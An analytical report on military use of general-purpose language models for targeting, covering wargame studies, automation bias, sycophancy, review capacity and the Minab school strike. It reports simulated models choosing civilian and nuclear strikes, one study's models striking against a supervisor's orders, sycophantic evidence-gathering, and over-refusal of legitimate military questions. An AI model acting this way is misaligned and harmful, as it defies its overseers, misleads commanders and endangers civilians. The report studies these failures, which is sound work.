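However, the strategy includes no instruction for the commander to wait, and its measures of success encourage the opposite. The AI office must report how quickly projects deploy, how much people use each system, and how it affects missions. Funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. None of these measures is an error rate, so a tool that invents witnesses in fluent prose could still score very well on usage.

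No public document states a targeting task, a tolerable failure rate and a result for any general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that corporate secrecy and military classification together keep outsiders from checking. The Pentagon may have run good tests in secret. It was trying out replacements for Claude in June 2026 and probably checked their output on classified material. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's leaders recently directed that Maven become a formal programme of record, which could bring it under regular test procedures.

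### What the replies would have to show

General-purpose models may be better at targeting than specialized ones, but showing this would require testing both on the same intercepts or images and publishing both error rates. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4, with careful prompting but no special medical training, beat Google's purpose-built medical model on a standard set of exam questions. That result is a reason not to assume that a narrow model must be safer. However, exam questions have agreed answers and complete information, which target files rarely have. Even if the general-purpose model made far fewer errors in a targeting test, it might still not be good enough to use.

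Another reply is that a model can be trained further on military material. This can teach it vocabulary, such as the dialect word for a launcher grip, and an army's report format. The tuned model would have to beat the untuned one on recent material it hadn't seen in training, for each task the army wanted to use it for. A tuned model that still answers every question is as open-ended as before. Tuning also fits badly with 30-day updates, since the army would have to tune and retest each new base model.

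A more promising approach is to test the people as well as the software. An error matters to the family at the mill only if it survives until the bomb drops, and the probability of that is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that people miss. If the model errs in at most 1 per cent of cases and reviewers miss at most 10 per cent of the errors, then at most 1 case in 1,000 goes wrong. By the rule above, testing the two parts separately takes about 300 clean trials of the model and 30 planted errors that reviewers catch every time, instead of 3,000 trials of the whole process, though the combined claim then holds with somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence.

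A test that plants errors for reviewers to find works only if those errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Testers tend to plant mistakes they can recognise themselves, such as a wrong date, but an invented witness who fits everything else in the file is much harder to catch. Reviewers would also have to work at wartime speed without knowing it was a test, and a comparison group would have to do the same work without the model.

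An army could begin with low-risk tasks and move towards targeting as evidence builds up. The Pentagon already does something like the first step. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Pentagon staff have been able to use ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work since 31 August, with ChatGPT meant for document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration. Both models first had to clear a security level that covers how safely a system stores and processes sensitive data, not whether its answers are true.

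With some three million potential users, the Pentagon could collect 3,000 trials in an afternoon, but they would test tasks such as filling in travel forms rather than targeting. Users will report a mistake in a travel form because they discover it when someone can't board a plane, while a mistake in a target file may never be discovered.

A better intermediate step would be to run the model alongside the people who now do the job, without showing its output to anyone who makes decisions. Linguists would keep translating calls, and testers would compare the model's translations with theirs. The cases would be real and current, and the model's failures would harm nobody. Armies that already require an Arabic speaker to review machine translations could start by counting that reviewer's corrections. Such a trial could validate one version of one model for translating particular dialects. An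 army would need a separate trial before letting the model suggest what the callers were planning.

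## What models recommend when asked to choose targets

A model could translate every call correctly, invent nothing, and still recommend the wrong targets. Suppose its file on the flour mill is accurate: the group assembles rockets there, and a family sleeps in the outbuilding. Someone has to decide whether to strike tonight, wait until the family leaves, or bomb the road outside. If a model ranks these options, it in effect gives some weight to the family's lives, even if nobody chose that weight.

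A model learns from histories, novels, forum arguments and the preferences of civilian raters, none of which settle how many civilian deaths destroying a railway bridge would justify. Officers also have dispositions that nobody chose, but an army trains them for years, and commanders learn how particular officers tend to judge. A bias in a model's rankings is also hard to see in a single case, because each recommendation may look defensible. Researchers therefore run models through many simulated conflicts and count what they choose.

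### Ninety simulated air wars

The most relevant of these studies is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, which Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute published in October 2025. In its scenario, Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on neighbouring Eastland, and four other countries decide how to respond. One language model plays all six countries. On each of 14 days, every country chooses up to three of 30 actions, and the model then receives a summary of the consequences.

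Half of the actions are strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit civilian ones such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five hit "dual-use" ones such as a port or power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A strike on a dual-use target can be lawful only if the target qualifies as a military objective and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive.

Drinkall ran the scenario 30 times with each of three models, setting ten runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. The rest of the text stayed the same.

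| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Days 10–14 with a civilian strike | 47% | 16% | 13% |

The list described the strike on the refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so the models did not mistake civilian targets for military ones. Such strikes were fairly rare, however. Six countries with three actions a day could take 252 actions in a run, and if the models chose at random, more than 40 of those would be against civilian targets.

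Civilian strikes became more common as the fighting went on, occurring on 2.5 per cent of the first four days and 25 per cent of the last five across all three models. The study also gives each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty score based on the three deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. A bridge scores 5 and a hospital 210. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early days to 27.7 in the late ones. These scores are rough, and the paper's lists of civilian targets are inconsistent, with one target appearing as an airport in one list and a school in another.

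Drinkall concludes that the choice of model predicts legal and moral risk better than the region. This is right for civilian targets, where region made no significant difference. Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once. It also made significantly more such strikes than Gemini, but not significantly more than the third model.

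For dual-use targets, the pattern is closer to the reverse. The models did not differ significantly, but Gemini struck 82 per cent more of these targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe. The dual-use result probably matters more in practice, because almost any officer would reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, while a proposal to bomb a railway station may be lawful and takes work to assess.

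The study's design limits how well these numbers apply to a real headquarters. The prompt contained no rules of engagement and no summary of the law of war. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may encourage strikes. Oceana's profile describes a state that sees military dominance as the clearest path to security, and the counts combine all six countries, so some of the civilian strikes may show a model playing an aggressor rather than giving its best advice. The models were instructed to treat their choices as having real consequences for human lives, but the instructions also mentioned "simulated resources". Nobody reviewed a strike before it took effect, whereas a real staff might have stopped the first one and changed what followed. The study also had no human comparison group.

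### Nuclear crises and the effect of a deadline

This method dates to two 2024 studies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one in which Rivera and colleagues had five models act as military and foreign-policy decision-makers. All escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

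In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where they led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

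Models used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. It reached all-out nuclear war twice. In the main text, Payne attributes both cases to a rule that randomly escalates some moves, but according to some of the footnotes, the model chose all-out war.

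Payne suspects that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until restraint meant certain defeat. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not fully explain why the model escalated. If Payne is right, tests without time pressure would make a model look safer than it is. Targeting often involves such pressure, because a vehicle may drive away or a leader may leave a building.

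The game's rules also favoured escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who conceded was likely to lose, which makes the lack of concessions less surprising.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Each crisis scenario was a single question with five possible answers. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

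GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and its results differ partly because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count answers. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent of its games, so the game's opponent, deadlines and reward for escalating probably account for much of the remaining difference. Neither study's figure is the model's "true" rate of recommending nuclear weapons, and its rate in a targeting cell would differ from both.

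Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the answer choices in a new order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Changing the country the model advised also had a large effect. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The researchers don't call this bias, since the two countries have different doctrines. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found a similar effect from wording. Framing the scenario around coercion raised the escalation rate across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6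 per cent.

### Legal compliance and refusals

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to planning an attack. Nine models drafted plans for 136 engagements from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three of the nine then marked all the plans against checklists written by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law on 92 per cent of the points tested, GPT-5.4 Pro on 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85 per cent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop near the front scored 31 to 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

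The ranking of the best models is uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were two of the three markers, so they helped to grade their own plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, individual models using the checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time, so marking errors could be as large as the gaps between the best models. The gap between large and small models is much too wide for either problem to explain.

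Li and colleagues also removed parts of the briefings. When they left out terrain and nearby civilians but kept troop numbers, models often reduced the decision to comparing those numbers instead of asking for more information or urging caution. An army that knows an enemy's strength but little about nearby civilians would give its model a similar briefing.

A model's refusals may not screen out unlawful attacks. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues in which eight models faced 322 requests for plain violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 per cent, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent. Yet GPT-4o chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. Refusing an openly criminal request and leaving a hospital off a list of possible strikes are apparently different abilities, so refusal tests don't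 measure how well a model avoids civilian targets.

Refusals also depend more on the topic than on the law. In *WARBENCH*, the three closed commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but its answers still broke the law more often.

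Models also refuse many legitimate military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote as realistic and common in military work. GPT-5.2 refused 95 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45 per cent and evaded another 13 per cent with generic answers or a change of subject. The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary military use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for armed forces and benefits if general-purpose ones look unhelpful.

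Soldiers need to ask about explosives and terrorist tactics, and a model that won't explain how an enemy hides weapons among civilians may make it harder to protect those civilians. An evasive answer is worse than an outright refusal, because it can be filed as if it were complete, whereas after a refusal the analyst at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Would rules of engagement correct this?

Defenders of military use can reply that nobody would deploy an off-the-shelf model without instructions. Soldiers receive rules of engagement, and a model can also be given them or trained further on military material. This is a strong reply to Drinkall's most shocking result. Ordinary software could remove hospitals and refugee camps from the target list before the model received it.

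There is some evidence that instructions help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two simple interventions, though only in one small model without safety training. In *WARBENCH*, having models reason step by step before answering raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 92 to 94.5 per cent, which still leaves a violation on about one point in 18. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

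Training an open OpenAI model on military material barely changed how often it refused. The resulting model, one of EdgeRunner's, refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, against 97.0 per cent for the original. But when FitzGerald and colleagues targeted the refusals directly, the share of questions answered rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent, while performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. This suggests that developers can change a disposition if they know about it and target it directly. However, the test counted only answers to legitimate questions, and a model that has stopped refusing those may also have stopped refusing unlawful ones.

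Rules work best for things that can be listed. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and most of the strikes that raised legal questions in Drinkall's runs were on dual-use targets. Armies do set numerical rules for such cases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. But that threshold applied to each strike separately, so a model could recommend any number of strikes on power stations, each expected to kill ten civilians, without reaching it.

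An army could also easily test this reply by putting its own rules into the prompt, running the same scenarios with and without a deadline, and comparing the results with those of its own officers. Each change of model, such as the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven, would require a new test. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly, so a replacement is likely to give different advice. An army also can't choose a model just because it looks the most restrained on one test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in those scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

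## Why operators defer to fluent machine advice

Armies answer most of the objections so far by pointing out that an officer reads the file and decides. The strength of that answer depends on how many of the machine's mistakes officers catch. The main reason to fear that they miss many is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer approves the strike on the mill because the file mentions launch tubes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the model's summary leaves out the family in the outbuilding, the officer may never ask who sleeps there. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, because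 nothing in the file looks suspicious.

The best-known military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. According to Breaking Defense, these were two of only 11 Patriot launches. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

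Patriot crews had reasons to trust the system. It had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the army expected heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to think. Training was mostly rote drills. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the problem after the shootdowns, later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

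People can also err by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. An army that taught its officers to distrust every recommendation would make mistakes like this one.

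### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

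People who were least familiar with AI switched their answers 19 per cent of the time when an algorithm advised them. The rate peaked at 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. People who trusted AI more also switched more often, and they paid more attention to whether the algorithm had been well tested. These rates include both right and wrong advice, so some of the reliance they measure was justified.

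Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones in which the algorithm was right. For trials in which it was wrong, they estimate the rates at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

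By the paper's count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But people counted as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials suggests that the figure includes people who were already right and so had no reason to switch. If so, both groups distrusted the algorithm much less than the figure implies.

Two other experiments also tested military personnel. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers films of a stranger holding a weapon, a phone or a camera near friendly troops, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Labels imitating an object detector's output, whether right or wrong, made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be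 wrong, and a group of 81 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports the results of what is evidently the same study, which he ran with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The study found no automation bias.

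Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars keep asserting, without evidence, that soldiers rubber-stamp AI targets. These experiments support him, at least against the claim that soldiers do so automatically. Their implications for a real targeting cell are less clear. In the aircraft and film experiments, people could check the advice by looking at the screen, but an officer reading about the mill can't see whether there are rockets inside. The Israeli comparison measures which source soldiers prefer, not how many wrong targets they catch. None of the three studies appears to have let participants converse with the machine.

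The Israeli result also seems to conflict with reports that officers spent 20 seconds checking each name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of these quick checks were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the officers were deferring more to their orders than to the machine, though the people on the list would have been no safer.

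### What fluent prose adds

Unlike a detector, a language model gives reasons for its output and can defend them if asked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that people are most likely to skip independent checks when under heavy mental load. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had access to AI, and did worse. In another study it describes, people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low, and some trusted the answers because they "sounded reasonable".

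*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn which models to trust. Civilian participants answered difficult two-choice questions, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, participants could not tell the two apart, and the unreliable model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the reliable one.

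In the experiments, conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, the closest equivalent to a detector's label. In one comparison, participants followed language models 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

Officers who approve targets mostly get no feedback on whether the model was right, since a strike can destroy the evidence of what a building held. They could therefore trust a model for a long time even if it is usually wrong about what is inside buildings.

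Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of adopting a model's reasoning "cognitive surrender". Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that their 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. Participants who trusted AI more accepted it more often, and those who enjoy hard thinking accepted it less often. These participants were not soldiers working on targets either. Military training alone cannot explain the gap between their 73 per cent and the West Point cadets' 8 per cent, because civilians in the aircraft task followed wrong advice only about 18 per cent of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the task, because comparing a picture of a wing with a guide is easier than finding the flaw in an argument.

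### How a hunch comes back as evidence

Language models are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This comes partly from the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers. If these people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training moves the model towards agreement, whether or not the user is right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe an experiment in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again, so companies have little commercial reason to remove sycophancy completely. Companies do sometimes act on it, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

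*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a common test that starts with a question a model answers correctly. Researchers add a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", and see whether the model changes its answer. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study in which simple statements like this made models agree with a wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and between 46.6 and 95.1 per cent depending on the model family. In another study, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. Newer models may do better. According to earlier work cited in *SWAY* (2026), sycophancy is much higher when users make a statement than when they ask a question, and first-person wording increases it.

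Suppose a commander thinks there is a one in four chance that the armed group has moved its rockets to the flour mill, and types, "They've moved the rockets to the mill, haven't they? Show me what supports that." The model searches months of reports and returns three items: lorries in the yard at night, a phone call about tubes, and a new padlock on the gate. All three are real and link to records, but the model leaves out the regular flour deliveries and the irrigation works across the road.

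If the commander assumes that each of the three items is twice as likely to appear if the rockets are at the mill than if they are not, the odds that they are there rise from 1:3 to 8:3, or from 25 to about 73 per cent. But the model was searching for supporting evidence, and it could probably have found three suspicious items about any busy mill. In that case the items are almost worthless as evidence, and the probability is still close to 25 per cent. Source links would not reveal the problem, because the model fabricated nothing.

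Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this for a perfectly rational, unbiased user who holds a hypothesis *h**. If an unbiased source draws new evidence *d* from p(*d* | truth), the user's beliefs gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic source draws *d* from p(*d* | *h**) instead. The user doesn't know this, so they update as usual and become ever more confident in *h**. Averaged over many such users, beliefs are the same after the first exchange as before it, so the group has learned nothing even though individuals have become surer.

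In another test of the idea, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but "increases by two" also fits. Participants stated a guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence, and they guessed again. The rule was found by 5.9 per cent of those who used GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who received random sequences of even numbers. The default model also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

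Subordinates flatter commanders too, and these studies don't show that a model does it more. A commander can order either a staff officer or a model to argue against the plan. However, commanders know that subordinates may want to please them. A list of records from a computer looks like the result of a neutral search, so commanders may not think to ask the model for the case against the plan.

### The arithmetic of review

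Let *N* be the number of targets a system recommends, *e* the share that are wrong, and *d* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. Then

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

If 2 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the 20 errors let two through, and reviewers who catch half let ten through. These rates are invented, as are the others in the table.

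| Error rate (*e*) | Share caught (*d*) | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 |

The model's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch are linked, because people relax when a machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If an army cuts the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but its reviewers then catch only half of the errors instead of 90 per cent, the number of wrong targets they approve rises from two to five per 1,000. The last row shows the best case for the machines, a model so accurate that it would be safer than the first row even if nobody checked it. No army has published either rate for a general-purpose model.

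A single value of *d* also hides a lot. Reviewers might catch nine in ten wrong coordinates but only one in ten missing families.

Catching errors takes time. Twenty reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift without a break have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If each claim takes two minutes to check, that is enough for the five claims on which a case for a strike might depend, but checking all 40 claims in every file would take about 111 reviewers. If two people had to check each target separately, the original 20 would have 7.2 minutes per check.

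US forces struck about a thousand targets on the first day in Iran, but that doesn't imply reviews this short, because planners prepare many targets well in advance. Somebody still has to check that an old file is up to date, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that forces work through their prepared list in about two weeks and then demand new targets. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have 42 minutes for each, and that may be the only review a target found that morning gets.

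### What approval can and cannot fix

The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure", since nobody can concentrate for long on a job that is mostly doing nothing. The Israeli experiments suggest this is too strong for officers who weigh each strike. But approval adds little when the officer has only the model's file to go on, because the officer can notice that the file contradicts itself but can't tell that "tubes" meant irrigation pipe.

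Shereshevsky's larger worry is that AI could lead armies to strike many more lawful targets, even if officers reviewed every file perfectly. A human staff might find a hundred such targets a year, and an AI system fifty a day. The law permits attacks on these targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. An officer who checks each file for errors would correctly approve all fifty, and the destruction would still grow. To prevent this, commanders and governments would have to limit the total number of strikes or demand a higher standard for each one.

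For errors, an army can try to raise *d*, most obviously through training. The cadets did resist bad advice better than civilians, but their training may not be the reason, since West Point selects its students. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course might make things worse by turning wary beginners into overconfident ones. The content of the training also matters, since Patriot crews were well drilled and still deferred to their system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards that test whether users understand a system's limits.

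Another method is to make reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's, but this is not enough by itself. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, as did those in Jones and colleagues' study, where a consistently wrong model still persuaded people almost half the time. A better version gives the reviewer different evidence. A linguist could listen to the call before seeing the translation, and a second analyst could assess the mill from the original records without reading the model's summary. A 2025 review cited in the West Point paper found that the most effective designs push people to verify a system's output independently.

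Showing how uncertain a system is helps some people. Cadets changed their decisions nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the young civilians barely distinguished between them. Warnings may therefore work on trained officers if the stated confidence is accurate. Explanations are riskier because a language model can produce a plausible one for a bad target as easily as for a good one. In the Israeli study, more detailed information made soldiers as willing to act on the system's recommendations as on a human's. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, and it may be, but it is an improvement only if the recommendations are trustworthy.

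A slower tempo seems necessary but helps less on its own than one might expect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the other half no such limit. The limit lowered accuracy overall, but faulty AI advice also misled people who had more time. An extra ten minutes at the mill would be much more useful if the officer spent them calling the linguist than rereading the file or asking the model whether it was sure.

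Immediate feedback has the best evidence behind it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it more than halved the consistently wrong model's success rate. Reviewers rarely get such feedback on real targets, but an army that planted errors to test them could also tell them at once when they missed one, while blocking the false files from reaching pilots. Feedback would not remove the problem, since faulty advice still reduced accuracy when Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payments for correct answers.

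The easiest remedy addresses sycophancy. Whenever a commander asks about a place, software could run a fixed search, such as "list everything recorded at this site in the past 60 days", and show the results beside the model's answer. The commander's hunch would not affect which records appeared. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people who received evidence chosen without regard to their guesses found the rule five times as often as those using the default model.

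Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon takes steps to keep its users mentally sharp or even monitors how AI affects them. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat said that, given the urgency, the Pentagon may not have put such measures in place. An army could begin to estimate its own *d* by logging how long reviewers spend on each nomination, how often they reject one, and what a second reviewer with access to the original records thinks of the ones they approved.

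## The Minab school strike and reliance on Maven

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and American targeting records still listed it as military. Officers had several chances to catch the mistake. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review reportedly cited reliance on Maven as one reason nobody did.

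### How a school stayed on a target list

Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated the building from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked out, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) mentions in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

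The American records did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, told Central Command that the building was a military target, and officers there created the coordinates from that outdated data. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site looked different. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

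The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked on them at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. Albergotti's military sources say Central Command would have removed the building from its target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

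Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used the procedure.

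### The strike and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, the staff called parents to collect their children early. The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran later concluded that two munitions had struck the school a short time apart. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by the activist outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's report as saying that the first hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the US uses among the countries in the war. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base.

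Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, cited in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The highest appears in a CNN report on the website of KEYT, a California television station. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, made the most careful count.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
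| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | most |
| Iranian officials, to The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |

The death toll of 182 is probably a misreading. It combines 168 children with 14 adults, but Airwars identified 34 dead adults, and AP gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone. Of those 34 adults, 26 worked at the school and five were parents, some of whom may have come in response to the phone calls. Accounts of the UN mission's report put its total at 156 or 157.

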